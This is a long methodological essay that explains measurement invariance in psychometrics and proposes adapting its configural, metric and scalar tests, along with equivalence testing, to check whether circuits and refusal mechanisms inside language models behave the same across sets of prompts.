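covariance of items j and k = λ_j λ_k φ

where λ_j is the loading of item j. Researchers look for the values that bring these predictions as close as possible to the data from all the groups at once. The procedure is known as multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis.

A trait has no natural zero or unit, so researchers set its average to 0 and its variance to 1 in one group. They can then estimate the average and variance in the other group, but only if at least some of the loadings and intercepts are the same in both. Otherwise the two groups are on different scales, and a difference of "half a unit" between them has no meaning.

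### Four levels of invariance

Researchers usually test invariance by adding one constraint at a time. They begin with configural invariance, which requires the same items to reflect the same traits in every group. This means Λ must have its zeros in the same places, and Meredith adds that corresponding loadings must have the same sign. The values can otherwise differ. Configural invariance lets us describe both groups with the same set of traits, but not compare their scores. It fails if, say, the sleep item belongs with the other anxiety items in group A but is unrelated to them in group B, or if one trait splits into two in one of the groups. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, explains that when configural invariance fails, the groups either have different traits or need different items to measure the same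 one.

Metric invariance adds the requirement that loadings be equal, meaning that a one-unit change in the trait changes a given item's score by the same amount in both groups. We can then compare how much the trait varies within each group. We can also compare how strongly it relates to something else, such as age, as long as age doesn't affect individual items in some other way. When metric invariance fails, an item's score changes more with the trait in one group than in the other.

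Scalar invariance also requires each item's intercept to be equal across groups. People with the same trait level then have the same expected answer to every item in both groups, so researchers can compare the groups' averages. If scalar invariance fails, people in one group give higher answers to some item, on average, than equally anxious people in the other.

Strict invariance also requires equal residual variances. Without it, two equally anxious people from different groups have the same expected score, but answers are noisier in one group than in the other. Most studies don't test for strict invariance, usually because unequal residual variances don't affect how we interpret a difference between the groups' averages on the trait. *Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems*, which links two questionnaires about children's behaviour, omits the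 test for this reason.

### A three-item example

Take a questionnaire with three items, each with a loading of 0.8. Both groups have an average anxiety of 0. Every intercept is 2, except that item 3 has an intercept of 3 in group B. The averages are then:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Group B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Group B if it were more anxious and all the intercepts were 2 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 7 |

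Group B scores one point higher in total. One unit of anxiety raises the total by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 points, so someone who trusts the total will conclude that group B is 1/2.4 ≈ 0.42 units more anxious. That is a sizeable difference if the trait has a standard deviation of 1, but the two groups are equally anxious.

If group B really were 0.42 units more anxious, the averages for all three items would rise by a third of a point, as in the bottom row. Instead, two don't change and one rises by a full point, which no single difference in anxiety could produce.

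We could not have found this out from item 3 alone, because it gives us one observed difference and there are two unknowns. Its average is 2 in group A and 3 in group B, which could equally well mean that its intercept is one point higher in group B or that group B is 1/0.8 = 1.25 units more anxious. Adding a second item would show that the items disagree, but not which of them works differently between the groups.

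Even three items don't settle the matter completely. Suppose that group B is 1.25 units more anxious, that item 3 works the same way in both groups, and that items 1 and 2 each have an intercept of 1 in group B. Their averages would be 1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2, as in the table. It is usually sensible to prefer the explanation in which only one item changed, but the data fit both equally well. If the groups were equally anxious but all three intercepts were 3 in group B, the data would fit a model with scalar invariance perfectly, and we would wrongly conclude that group B is 1.25 units more anxious. A general tendency to agree with statements could raise all three intercepts, and no test of invariance on these items would detect it.

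For a metric failure, set all the intercepts back to 2 and halve the loading of item 3 in group B, from 0.8 to 0.4. The expected totals now depend on how anxious a person is:

| Anxiety | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

Calm people in group B score higher than equally calm people in group A, while anxious people in group B score lower than equally anxious people in group A. If both groups have an average anxiety of 0, every item has the same average in both groups, so the averages don't reveal the problem. But suppose a treatment then lowers everyone's anxiety by one unit. The average total falls by 2.4 points in group A and by only 2.0 in group B, so the treatment appears to work less well in group B.

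This failure shows up in the covariances between items. If anxiety has a variance of 1 in both groups, items 1 and 2 have a covariance of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in both. Items 1 and 3 also have a covariance of 0.64 in group A, but in group B it is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If the only difference were that anxiety had half the variance in group B, all the covariances there would be 0.32, including the one between items 1 and 2.

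A metric failure can occur even when the groups understand an item in the same way. Meredith describes a case in which everyone's answers follow the same S-shaped curve, steep in the middle of the trait's range and flat towards either end. If each group occupies only a short stretch of the curve, a straight line fits each group well enough, but the line is steeper, and the loading therefore larger, for a group in the middle than for one near the top.

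### Comparing individuals

Many researchers regard scalar invariance as sufficient because they want to compare group averages. Meredith was also thinking of employers and universities, which use tests to choose between individuals, and he insisted that this requires strict invariance. Suppose two equally able applicants from different groups both have an expected score of 8, and the cut-off is 9. If the residuals in their total scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 2 in the second, the applicant from the first group has a 16% chance of reaching the cut-off and the other has a 31% chance.

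Someone who uses test results has a slightly different problem, because they know the score and want to infer the trait. According to Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, researchers often assume that scalar invariance covers this case too, and it does not. Since any score is partly noise, the best estimate of a person's trait lies somewhere between the level that their score suggests and the average of their group. Two people with the same score but different group averages therefore have different expected traits. If group A has an average of 0, and scalar invariance holds, the gap is

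gap = κ_B (1 − ω_B) + (ω_B − ω_A) C

where κ_B is the average trait level in group B, ω (omega) is the share of the variance in total scores that comes from the trait, and C is how far the score lies from group A's average, converted into units of the trait. The gap is zero for every score only if the groups have the same average trait level and the same omega.

Sočan applied this to a ten-item resilience scale, comparing people with higher and lower levels of education. The scalar model fitted well. The more educated group's average was 0.342 standard deviations higher, and its omega was lower (0.788 against 0.840). For a score equal to the less educated group's average, the gap is 0.342 × (1 − 0.788) ≈ 0.07 in favour of the more educated person. The gap shrinks as scores rise, disappears at a score of 32.8 out of 40, and then reverses. These errors are small, as they generally will be when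 omega is high in both groups. Still, the same score can mean different things for members of different groups even when a test has scalar invariance.

### How researchers compare the models

Each level of invariance corresponds to a model with all the constraints of the level below, plus some new ones. Statisticians call such models nested. The more constrained model can never fit the data better, so psychologists check how much worse it fits. They traditionally measure misfit with chi-square (χ²), which grows as the averages and covariances predicted by the model get further from those in the data. If the new constraints are true, chi-square should increase by about the number of new constraints. A much larger increase is evidence against them.

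In his own example, Meredith analysed 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men, all aged about 53. A model that let some of the intercepts differ between the sexes had a chi-square of 143.27. When he required all the differences between the sexes to come from the underlying abilities, the chi-square rose to 191.05, an increase of about 48 for 8 constraints, so scalar invariance failed. One of the tests responsible measured general knowledge, and Meredith thought this was almost certainly because these men had more education than the women.

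The trouble with chi-square is that it also grows with the number of people. The same trivial discrepancy can pass unnoticed in a sample of 200 and be overwhelmingly significant in a sample of 20,000. Researchers therefore turned to other measures of fit, above all the comparative fit index (CFI):

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of averages, variances and covariances in the data minus the number of values the model estimates. The zeros mark a baseline model in which no two items are related. A CFI of 1 indicates an excellent fit, and 0 means the model fits no better than the baseline.

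In 2002, Cheung and Rensvold simulated comparisons between two groups and examined how 20 such indexes changed when they added invariance constraints. They recommended the change in CFI, along with two less familiar indexes, because it didn't depend on the sample size or the complexity of the model. Their rule is that CFI should not fall by more than 0.01. In 2007, Chen proposed limits for two more indexes. RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) measures misfit per degree of freedom, and SRMR (standardised root mean square residual) measures the typical gap between the predicted and observed correlations. Studies such as *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* now use this set of limits:

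| Index | Limit when adding equal loadings | Limit when adding equal intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| CFI | Falls by 0.010 | Falls by 0.010 |
| RMSEA | Rises by 0.015 | Rises by 0.015 |
| SRMR | Rises by 0.030 | Rises by 0.010 |

These limits are conventions, and the same study notes that there is no consensus on them. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated data that were not invariant and suggested a limit of 0.002 for CFI, five times stricter than the usual one. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* reports that, with this limit, 400 people are enough to detect only large violations, while 800 are generally adequate.

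The verdict can also depend on which index the researchers use. *A multigroup structural equation modeling analysis of students' perception, motivation, and performance* compared male and female students. Requiring equal intercepts raised chi-square by 70.15 for 15 constraints, which is strong evidence against scalar invariance. But CFI fell from 0.976 to 0.966, the largest drop permitted, and the study concluded that scalar invariance held. In *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, Putnick and Bornstein (2016) reviewed psychologists' use of these tests and found that those who reported indexes such as CFI tended to achieve higher levels of invariance. This doesn't show how often the lenient verdict was wrong, but researchers who hope to pass have a reason to prefer CFI.

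A small change in fit also means little if the model fitted badly to begin with. In *Psychometric evaluation of the Australian interprofessional socialisation and valuing scale*, CFI fell by only 0.002 and 0.005 as the constraints were added, and the study concluded that all three levels of invariance held. But CFI was only 0.840 at the configural stage, below the common rule of thumb of at least 0.95. If the same set of traits describes neither group well, it is unclear what equal loadings on those traits mean. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that researchers have long neglected to test the configural model properly, leaving a large backlog of deficient assessments. A stricter fixed threshold wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because such thresholds carry over poorly from one kind of model to another, as *Construct validation of HER-WELL* explains.

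None of these indexes measures how wrong the comparison between the groups will be, which is what most readers want to know. In the three-item example, the faulty item created a false difference of 0.42 units. In a 30-item questionnaire with the same loadings, one such item would create a false difference of 1/24, or about 0.04, which we could safely ignore. Estimating this error directly, as Sočan does for individuals, is more informative than reporting that CFI fell by 0.008.

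### Partial invariance

Many questionnaires fail the scalar test, but researchers rarely want to abandon the comparison. In 1989, Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén proposed a compromise called partial invariance, in which researchers let the loadings or intercepts that differ take separate values in each group and keep the others equal. The items whose loadings and intercepts stay equal are called anchors, and they put the two groups on the same scale.

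In the three-item example, we would free the intercept of item 3 and use items 1 and 2 as anchors. The model would then correctly estimate that the groups don't differ in anxiety. But if we added up the answers, group B would still score one point higher.

*Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) uses this approach to compare White Americans with other racial groups. It argues that full scalar invariance is often unrealistic, especially for scales whose items cover quite different things. It also fits a model that assumes full scalar invariance, to gauge how much wrongly assuming it would change the results.

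Deciding which items to free is the difficult part. Cheung (2025) lists several methods, the oldest of which uses modification indices. Each index estimates how much chi-square would fall if a particular constraint were removed. Researchers remove the constraint with the largest index, refit the model, and repeat until the fit is acceptable. Alignment, a newer method for comparing many groups, doesn't require any item to be exactly equal across groups. It searches for a solution in which most differences are small and a few are large.

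Both methods assume that most items work the same way, as we did when interpreting the three-item example. If we had chosen item 3 as the anchor and freed items 1 and 2, the model would have fitted the averages just as well and given a difference of 1.25 units. Lai (2021) warns that although partial invariance removes bias when researchers free the right items, flagging the wrong ones can add to it. The usual calculations also ignore the uncertainty in the search, so the final estimate looks more precise than it is.

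Researchers sometimes let the intercepts of most items on a questionnaire differ between groups. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* compared parents' and teenagers' answers about parenting, and followed the rule that two items with equal intercepts are enough for each trait. For parents' support of autonomy, it let every item's intercept differ except two. The study cites a simulation in which unbiased results were possible even when 80% of the items differed. But researchers running a simulation know which items don't differ, whereas the comparison of averages in this study depends on two items that were chosen because they agreed with each other.

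### Is invariance necessary?

Some researchers reject the assumption we have made so far, that a comparison is suspect unless the test is at least partly invariant. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) discuss international surveys of values, where comparisons between dozens of countries routinely fail invariance tests. They argue that a main cause of these failures is the arithmetic of scales with a fixed top and bottom. Many methodologists instead take such a failure as proof that people in different countries understand the questions differently.

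For example, on a scale from 1 to 5, if a country's average is 3, the variance of the answers can be as high as (3 − 1) × (5 − 3) = 4. If the average is 4.8, the variance can't exceed (4.8 − 1) × (5 − 4.8) = 0.76, because most people must choose the top answer. Items that barely vary can't covary much, so their loadings tend to be lower. A country can therefore fail the test because its people strongly agree with the statements, which may be what the researchers wanted to find out. Welzel and colleagues prefer to check whether the countries' averages correlate as expected with outside facts.

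Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of these arguments are mistaken. On the arithmetic, they say Welzel and colleagues overlook existing methods for answers in ordered categories. These methods assume that a continuous, unbounded response lies behind each answer and that people move to the next category when it crosses a threshold, so the loadings don't automatically fall when many people answer near the top of the scale. But these methods have limits. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) show in *Does strict invariance matter?* that scalar invariance permits comparisons of average trait levels when items have several ordered answers, but not when they have only two.

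A deeper disagreement is about what a trait is. The factor model is reflective, meaning it assumes that the trait causes the answers, as anxiety might cause both worry and poor sleep. In a formative measure, the items make up the trait, as income, education and occupation make up social status. The items don't have to correlate, so it matters less if their correlations differ between countries. Welzel and colleagues believe that values are formative, and Meuleman and colleagues respond that Welzel's group hasn't given enough theoretical reason to think so. If values are formative, the factor model is wrong for them, and we would learn little from a failed invariance test. But researchers would then need another way to justify which items they include and how they weight them.

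Relying on outside facts has a weakness too. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agree that a single statistical tool shouldn't be applied too narrowly, but argue that a scale can show the expected correlations and still be systematically biased. Suppose that countries' true averages correlate at 0.8 with the quality of their government, and that translation errors add bias with half the variance of those true averages. If the bias is unrelated to government, the correlation falls only to 0.8/√1.5 ≈ 0.65. That would still look like strong support for the scale, even though many pairs of countries would be in the wrong order. In a rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) say they have proved mathematically that differences between countries' averages on such scales produce non-invariance. Even if they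 are right, a failed test would only be inconclusive, and the comparison could still be unsound.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke object to the requirement on more general grounds. In the three-item example, the differences between the groups are 0, 0 and 1, which average a third of a point. They consider this average meaningful, just as a drug's average effect is meaningful even if it helps some patients more than others. Freeing item 3 amounts to deciding that its difference doesn't count, and they argue that this decision needs a non-statistical reason. If item 3 asks about panic attacks, and panic attacks are more common in group B, removing the item's influence would remove part of the difference the researchers set out to measure. Another problem is that, with three or more groups, the comparison between A and B may depend on different items from the one between A and C.

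Raykov (2024) replies in *Measurement Invariance is Not Sufficient for Meaningful and Valid Group Comparisons* that even an invariant test doesn't guarantee a valid comparison, which is compatible with the previous position. As we saw earlier, a uniform tendency to agree would pass every invariance test and still produce a false difference of 1.25 units.

In some data, the choice of method makes little practical difference. In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt compared social and political trust in 39 countries, using answers from 546,954 people. Simple country averages of the items were practically indistinguishable from factor scores that allowed for small departures from invariance. Both sets of scores come from the same answers, though, so their agreement can't rule out a bias that affects all the items.

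The critics are right that no one needs an invariance test to report that people in group B gave higher answers on average. But the claim that group B is more anxious depends on an assumption about how anxiety produces those answers, even if the comparison is called an average. Here a failed test is useful even to someone who accepts Robitzsch and Lüdtke's argument, because it identifies item 3 as the one to investigate. Researchers could then ask people in both groups why they answered it as they did. If people in group B describe panic attacks, the item should probably stay in the comparison, and if they describe night shifts, it should not.

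## How can those checks be turned into tests of a circuit?

An invariance test needs groups, people, a trait, and answers that depend on the trait. None of these has an obvious counterpart inside a language model, and the right counterparts depend on what we want to compare. We might ask whether a score means the same thing on two tasks, such as whether a faithfulness of 0.85 is equally good on both. Or we might ask whether the mechanism is the same on two sets of prompts.

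| In a questionnaire | Comparing scores | Comparing mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Tasks, models or sets of prompts | Sets of prompts |
| People | Circuits | Prompts |
| Trait | How good a circuit is | A variable inside the model, such as how harmful a request is |
| Answers | The circuit's faithfulness on each prompt | The model's output |

Whether two sets of prompts use the same mechanism is a separate question from whether their faithfulness scores are comparable. Two tasks could rely on entirely different circuits and still have comparable scores. A model could also use the same mechanism on two sets of prompts without the scores being comparable, for example because ablation hurts performance more on long prompts than on short ones.

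### Comparing faithfulness scores

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about circuits, contains the most explicit proposal for comparing scores. Its formal specification dates from May 2026. The framework organises existing measurements, such as ablation and patching, under criteria from other sciences, and introduces no new measurements. Invariance is one of these criteria.

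Mechanistic Validity's *F07 — Measurement Invariance* gives the example of faithfulness scores of 0.85 on both the John-and-Mary task and subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose between forms such as "is" and "are". If the John-and-Mary prompts vary less, 0.85 may be easier to reach there. The page then restates the three levels and the factor equation, with circuit quality as the trait. Metric invariance would mean that an equal improvement in quality raises the score equally on both tasks, and scalar invariance would mean that equally good circuits get equal scores.

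The test it proposes is much simpler than the equation. Researchers score a set of circuits on both tasks and check whether the ranking stays the same. A rank correlation above 0.9 counts as strong invariance, so any comparison between the tasks is valid. Between 0.7 and 0.9, only the order of the circuits is comparable. Below 0.7, the score means different things on the two tasks.

A preserved ranking is much weaker evidence than equal loadings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five circuits score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on task A, and that a circuit's score on task B is always 0.6 plus 0.4 times the score that a circuit of the same quality gets on A. The scores on B are then 0.80, 0.84, 0.88, 0.92 and 0.96. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, but a circuit that scores 0.85 on B is only as good as one that scores 0.625 on A. Someone relying on the rank correlation could still treat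 0.85 on B as equal to 0.85 on A, which is the mistake the test was supposed to prevent.

The correlation can also be low when nothing is wrong with the score, because the circuits really are better at different tasks. A circuit found on the John-and-Mary task should do well there and badly on subject-verb agreement, while a circuit found on agreement should do the opposite. If both kinds of circuit were scored on both tasks, the ranking on one task would be the reverse of the ranking on the other.

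The project's second check uses differential item functioning, a method from educational testing for finding items on which people from different groups perform differently despite having the same overall score. Here the items are prompts, and Mechanistic Validity treats flags on more than 20% of them as substantial non-invariance. This is closer to a scalar test, but both groups must have answered the same items. The check can therefore compare two models on the same prompts, but not two tasks whose prompts differ, since a sentence about John and Mary isn't part of the agreement task. It also misses cases where a task inflates the scores on all of its prompts equally, because the overall score rises with them and no single prompt stands out.

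As a practical substitute, Mechanistic Validity suggests subtracting the score that the same method gets on an untrained copy of each model. In its illustration, the untrained baselines are 0.44 for GPT-2 small and 0.29 for a Pythia model, and the trained models score 0.04 and 0.02 higher, respectively. Subtraction corrects for unequal intercepts but not for unequal loadings, so we still couldn't say that the gain in GPT-2 was twice the gain in Pythia.

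### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

In another part of the project, Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M2 — Invariance* proposes comparing average scores across prompt templates with Welch's ANOVA. This statistical test gives the probability (p) of differences at least as large as those observed if the true averages were equal. The score passes if p is above 0.05.

Under this rule, the easiest way to pass is to collect very little data. In an invented example, scores on single prompts have a standard deviation of 0.3, and a researcher has decided that a difference of up to 0.05 between two templates doesn't matter.

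| Prompts per template | Observed difference | p | 90% confidence interval | Rule "p > 0.05" | Is the difference within ±0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.21 | −0.04 to 0.28 | Pass | Unknown |
| 200 | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.07 to 0.17 | Fail | No |
| 20,000 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | 0.005 to 0.015 | Fail | Yes |

The score passes only in the first row, where 20 prompts are too few to draw a conclusion from. It fails in the last row even though there is strong evidence there that the templates are practically the same.

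*Measurement Validity*, the formal specification in Mechanistic Validity, also requires that scores for models of different sizes differ by no more than the standard deviation across random seeds. A noisier method is therefore allowed a larger difference. The specification limits this problem by also requiring either a reliability of at least 0.7 between two independent samples of prompts or a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.10.

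The usual remedy is equivalence testing, which Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain for biologists. The most common version consists of two one-sided tests:

1. Choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter, such as 0.05.
2. Test the hypothesis that the true difference is greater than +0.05.
3. Test the hypothesis that it is less than −0.05.
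4. If the data reject both hypotheses, conclude that the two averages are equivalent for practical purposes.

At the usual 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.05 and +0.05, which is true only in the last row of the table. The burden of proof is now on whoever claims the mechanism is the same, and weak data give the verdict "unknown".

Psychologists' invariance tests traditionally had the same flaw. In *Advances in Measurement Invariance and Mean Comparison of Latent Variables*, Jiang, Mai and Yuan (2017) criticize researchers for moving up to the next level whenever chi-square is not significant, because any violation they failed to detect carries over into the next test. They recommend that researchers instead start from the hypothesis that the misfit is larger than a tolerable size, and move up only if they can reject it.

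No formula determines how large a difference is tolerable, so someone has to choose. Drug regulators treat two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio between them falls within 0.80 to 1.25, but Tomek and colleagues stress that the right bounds depend on the consequences of being wrong. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the bounds in advance. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops tests for people who set them after seeing the data. For a circuit, it makes sense to set the bounds by asking how much the score could change before we would stop relying on the circuit.

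Equivalence is expensive to show. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) applied these tests to replications in cancer biology that had reported no effect, and 11 of the studies remained inconclusive. Interpretability researchers are in a better position because another prompt costs almost nothing. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a simple bound for any score between 0 and 1. To estimate its average to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to have

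n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs of the model. For 95% confidence, that is 738 runs for a precision of 0.05 and 18,445 for a precision of 0.01. The bound assumes that researchers fix n beforehand. Those who look at the results as they come in and stop when they like them need wider intervals, which Asiaee also derives.

### Has anyone tested invariance inside a model?

Most applications of invariance to language models concern their answers. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people with models that imitated them and found that the two shared only part of the structure, with persistent differences in loadings. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) compares giving a model a personality test to using a medical device on a robot, where the device may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

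*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) does look at activations. Its models were given a person's answers to one questionnaire and had to complete another on that person's behalf. The study treats as separate questions whether information about the second questionnaire can be decoded, whether the directions for related traits are arranged as they are in people, and whether steering (adding a direction to the activations) changes the answers. It doesn't compare loadings or intercepts between groups.

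Mechanistic Validity's *A12 — Transportability (Pearl & Bareinboim)* proposes a measure of whether a circuit is invariant across models. The measure is 1 minus the ratio of the number of differences between the two circuits to the sum of their sizes, and values above 0.8 are treated as evidence that the circuit transfers. If the differences are edges that appear in only one circuit, this is another measure of overlap, and two 100-edge circuits with a Jaccard overlap of 0.43 would score 0.6. Neither number measures loadings or intercepts. The script for a formal analysis of transportability doesn't exist yet.

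The closest precedent is *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), which tests whether larger models respond more strongly when steered towards concepts such as Paris. Larger models did respond more strongly under a common pipeline, but the same nominal strength ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, depending on the model. Wu and colleagues call the trend "not measurement-invariant". When they expressed strength as a fraction of that length and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, the slope was 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.11 to 0.73). They rightly decline to conclude that size makes no difference, since the interval leaves room for a moderate increase.

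They also compared two sets of prompts directly by checking whether neurons that respond to a number written as "17" respond in the same way to "seventeen". For neurons that prefer numbers of a certain size, the correlation between the two response curves was 0.59 to 0.70 in three model families, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. But correlation doesn't measure slope or intercept, so a neuron that responded half as strongly to words as to digits could still have a correlation of 1.

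### A protocol for comparing mechanisms

No published study appears to have tested all three levels on a mechanism inside a model. The protocol below is therefore a proposal, and researchers have yet to show that it works in practice. Some of its parts have precedents. What is new is the order of the tests and the translation of the levels:

| Level | In the factor model | In a circuit |
|---|---|---|
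| Configural | The same items reflect the same trait, with loadings of the same sign | The circuit from each set works on the other, and the variable pushes the output in the same direction on both |
| Metric | Equal loadings | The same change in the variable changes the output by the same amount |
| Scalar | Equal intercepts | The same value of the variable goes with the same average output |

As an illustration, say we want to know whether a model refuses requests in the same way in single questions (set A) and at the end of long conversations (set B). Let v be an internal variable for how harmful the request is, which we read along a fixed direction at a fixed layer. Let y be the logit of a word that opens a refusal minus the logit of a word that opens a helpful answer, so the model tends to refuse when y is positive. For set g, the average output is

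y = τ_g + λ_g v

where the slope λ is the loading and τ is the intercept.

Before running anything on set B, researchers name the variable by writing down its layer and direction. They also write down the interventions they will make, the two populations of prompts, and the size of difference they will tolerate. Otherwise, they could search through thousands of directions until they found one that behaved alike on both sets. Asiaee recommends stating the distribution of interventions as carefully as the distribution of inputs, because swapping 10% of the variables in an explanation tests a different claim from swapping half of them.

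Committing to a prediction in this way has precedents. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) fixed the layers, the method for constructing the direction, and six predictions with numerical pass marks for each model. It recorded these in version control before computing any results on held-out data. In Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, researchers similarly register a prediction, intervene at several strengths, and then test whether the claim generalises.

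Extracting a circuit twice from the same distribution can give two different circuits. To account for this noise, researchers should draw two independent samples from A and two from B, extract a circuit from each, and compare the differences between A and B with those within A and within B. This is the same idea as Sun and Toneva's siblings. Researchers should not test a circuit on any of the prompts used to find it.

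If the noise is too large, more prompts may help. When two samples agree with a reliability of ρ, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that using n times as many prompts will raise it to nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Mechanistic Validity gives the example of a reliability of 0.6 with 50 prompts, which should rise to 0.75 with 100. If it doesn't, the noise comes from something other than having too few prompts.

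To test the configural level, researchers run the circuit from A on B and the circuit from B on A. Both directions are necessary because if A's circuit contains everything B needs plus some extra heads, it will succeed on B while B's circuit fails on A. The two circuits should be compared on the same prompts, for example by checking whether A's circuit is about as faithful on B as B's own. Comparing the faithfulness of A's circuit on A with its faithfulness on B would require the two scores to be comparable, which we can't yet assume.

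Transfer shows that the same components are sufficient on both sets, but they might carry different signals on each. So researchers should also patch across the sets by taking the value of v from a harmful request in A, putting it into a harmless request in B, and checking that y rises, then doing the same from B to A. They should replace only the part of the activation along the chosen direction, because the rest may contain other information about the prompt. If y rises on one set and falls on the other, the loadings have opposite signs, and the mechanism fails at the configural level even if its components are identical.

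**To test the metric level**, researchers set v to several values on prompts from each set, record the average output, and compare the slopes of output against v. An equivalence test could require the 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. These limits come from pharmacology, and there is no reason to think they suit every circuit.

Summarising such a curve by its slope makes sense only if the curve is close to a straight line. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) checked this when steering a Llama model towards moral concerns. Straight lines fitted the responses for care, fairness and sanctity with R² above 0.97, and their slopes were 0.239, 0.191 and 0.187. These slopes compare concepts, but the same measurement would work for comparing two sets of prompts.

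**Test the scalar level.** If the slopes match, researchers compare the intercepts, again with a margin set in advance. They can also take the value of v at which the output crosses zero on A and check whether it still separates refusals from helpful answers on B. If the slopes don't match, there is no single difference in intercepts to report, because the gap between the lines is

(τ_B − τ_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) v

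and depends on v. We could make it vanish at v = 0 just by moving the zero point to where the lines cross.

An unrelated task, such as the John-and-Mary task, can serve as a control. Its circuit, cut to the same size as the refusal circuit, should fail to reproduce refusals. If it succeeds, the transfer test is too easy. Changing v should also barely affect whether the model picks Mary. If the effect is large, the edit may be damaging the whole model, which could produce matching slopes on A and B that have nothing to do with refusal. Edits of the same size in random directions also help rule this out.

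**Partial failures are worth reporting.** "The circuit transfers and the slopes match, but the intercept is 0.4 higher in long conversations" is more useful than "the circuit generalises" or "it doesn't generalise". Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* similarly make partial passes the default and reject any single summary score. If researchers also record what several downstream components do as v changes, they may be able to locate the failure, much as psychologists can identify which item has a different intercept.

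### A worked example with invented numbers

Let A be single questions and B the ends of long conversations, as before, and let C be requests inside coding tasks. Suppose that the circuits transfer in both directions between all three sets, that raising v makes refusal more likely everywhere, and that researchers who set v by intervention find these lines:

- On A, y = −0.5 + 1.2v
- On B, y = 0.7 + 1.2v
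- On C, y = −0.5 + 0.3v

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at v = −1 | −1.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Output at v = 0 | −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Output at v = 1 | 0.7 | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| Value of v where the output crosses zero | 0.42 | −0.58 | 1.67 |

A and B have configural and metric invariance but not scalar invariance. A unit of v adds 1.2 to the output on both, but the model is more likely to refuse in long conversations at every value of v. Comparing the slopes alone would not reveal this difference. Suppose a company predicts a refusal whenever v is above 0.42, the threshold that works on A. On B, the average output is positive whenever v is above −0.58, so the company would wrongly predict no refusal for every typical prompt with v between −0.58 and 0.42. If v has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on B, that is about 38% of the prompts.

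C fails at the metric step because its slope is a quarter of A's. A researcher who tested only v = 0 would have wrongly concluded that B was the exception, because A and C have the same output there and B's differs.

The two failures have different practical consequences. On B, the company can lower the threshold by one unit, and interventions will have the same effect as on A. On C, a new threshold of 1.67 would correct the predictions but would not make the intervention as effective as on A. If the model is about to comply with a harmful request and y is −0.5, adding one unit of v raises y to 0.7 on A but only to −0.2 on C, where the model still complies.

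Decisions on single prompts can differ even when the lines are identical, because the lines describe averages. As with the two equally able applicants, the same threshold can give different error rates if individual outputs vary more around the line on one set of prompts than on the other.

### Where the analogy strains

In the factor model, the trait causes the answers and the answers don't affect one another. Components of a circuit reflect a variable but also affect one another. One head's output becomes another's input, and disabling a head can activate its backups. Their activations would be correlated even if no single variable caused them, so fitting a factor model to them would be a mistake. The protocol avoids this by changing v and measuring the output, but it assumes that v is a real variable in the network and not a convenient summary of several.

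Responses to steering also saturate. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves for a simplified model that the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger, and it reports mostly S-shaped curves in real models. As in Meredith's example, two sets of prompts can have different slopes because they lie on different parts of the same curve. Very strong steering can have the opposite effect and make different mechanisms look the same. The paper also proves that, at extreme strengths, a transformer's output no longer depends on the prompt, so any two prompt distributions will agree perfectly.

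In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered six models at many strengths, both in ordinary chat and as agents using tools. Researchers often summarise such a comparison as the ratio of the effects in the two settings. For one Llama model, this ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 depending on the strength. The full curves of effect against strength were easier to interpret. The maximum effect was nearly identical in the two settings, but the strength needed to reach half of it rose from 4.8 to 5.9 in the Llama model and fell from 33.0 to 20.6 in a Qwen model.

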